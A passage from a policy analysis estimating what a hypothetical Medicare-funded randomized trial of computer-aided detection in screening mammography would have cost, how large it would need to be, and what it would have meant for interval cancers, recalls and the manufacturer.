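The timetable allows a year to organise the trial, a year to enrol women, two years to follow the last women enrolled and nine months for analysis. The assumed rate of 2.0 interval cancers per 1,000 women is about right. In Fenton's 2007 study, radiologists without CAD missed about 1.0 cancer per 1,000 mammograms, or 2.0 per 1,000 women over two yearly screenings. The trial would include about 704,000 mammograms, close to the 750,000 that Fenton's group estimated for a reliable test of sensitivity.

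Medicare could have paid only for its own patients. If they made up a third of the 4,000 women screened at each facility each year, the trial would have needed about 264 facilities, roughly 3 percent of those in the country. Radiologists were already using CAD for about 4 or 5 percent of Medicare's screening mammograms in 2001, so there were probably enough machines for the trial.

If CAD had performed as in Fenton's 2007 study, the recall rate would have risen by about three percentage points. A trial can detect a difference that large with fewer than 2,000 women per group, so the first check would have found it, probably in 2002. If CAD had instead performed as in the 2015 study, with no effect on recalls, the trial would have continued to the end. The separate fee would then have stopped on 1 January 2006 because interval cancers had not fallen, rather than lasting until the end of 2016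 as it did.

The trial would have cost about $39 million, less than a quarter of the roughly $163 million Medicare paid in CAD fees from 2001 to 2009. Fees of $15 for each of 704,000 mammograms would have come to about $10.6 million, and the research, at PRISM's $40 per mammogram, would have added $28 million.

### What the rule would cost a tool that works

Suppose instead that CAD had reduced interval cancers by a fifth, preventing about 200 for every million mammograms. Judging from Medicare's fees, radiologists read about a million of its patients' mammograms with CAD in 2003. Since use was growing quickly, the total from 2001 to 2005 was perhaps 5 million. If, without the fee, no facility outside the trial had bought CAD, about 1,000 women, minus about 70 whom the trial would have helped, would have missed an earlier diagnosis. Many of them would have recovered anyway, but some might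 have died because of the delay.

Those women have to be weighed against the women the rule would protect from a tool that doesn't work. In Fenton's 2011 study, the false-positive rate rose by about one percentage point with CAD. Over 5 million mammograms, that is about 50,000 more women called back who did not have cancer, some of whom would have had a biopsy. A missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm, so someone confident in 2001 that CAD worked could reasonably have objected to the rule, but the early evidence did not justify much confidence.

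An effective tool could also fail the trial by chance. With 80 percent power, a program that truly cuts interval cancers by a fifth has a one in five chance of missing statistical significance. Raising the power to 90 percent would reduce that chance to one in ten but require about 236,000 women per group. If the result narrowly missed significance, CMS could use its one-year extension to enrol more women before deciding.

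Over those four years, the manufacturer could have sold CAD only to the trial's facilities and to others willing to buy it without a fee. A small company might not have survived on those sales, even with a good product. If the company also had to pay for the research, only large firms could afford to try. Medicare or a public research fund should pay most of the cost of a trial this size, because the public benefits from the result, favourable or not. The manufacturer could supply the software free, and competitors that later wanted the fee would have to test their products against the one that had passed.
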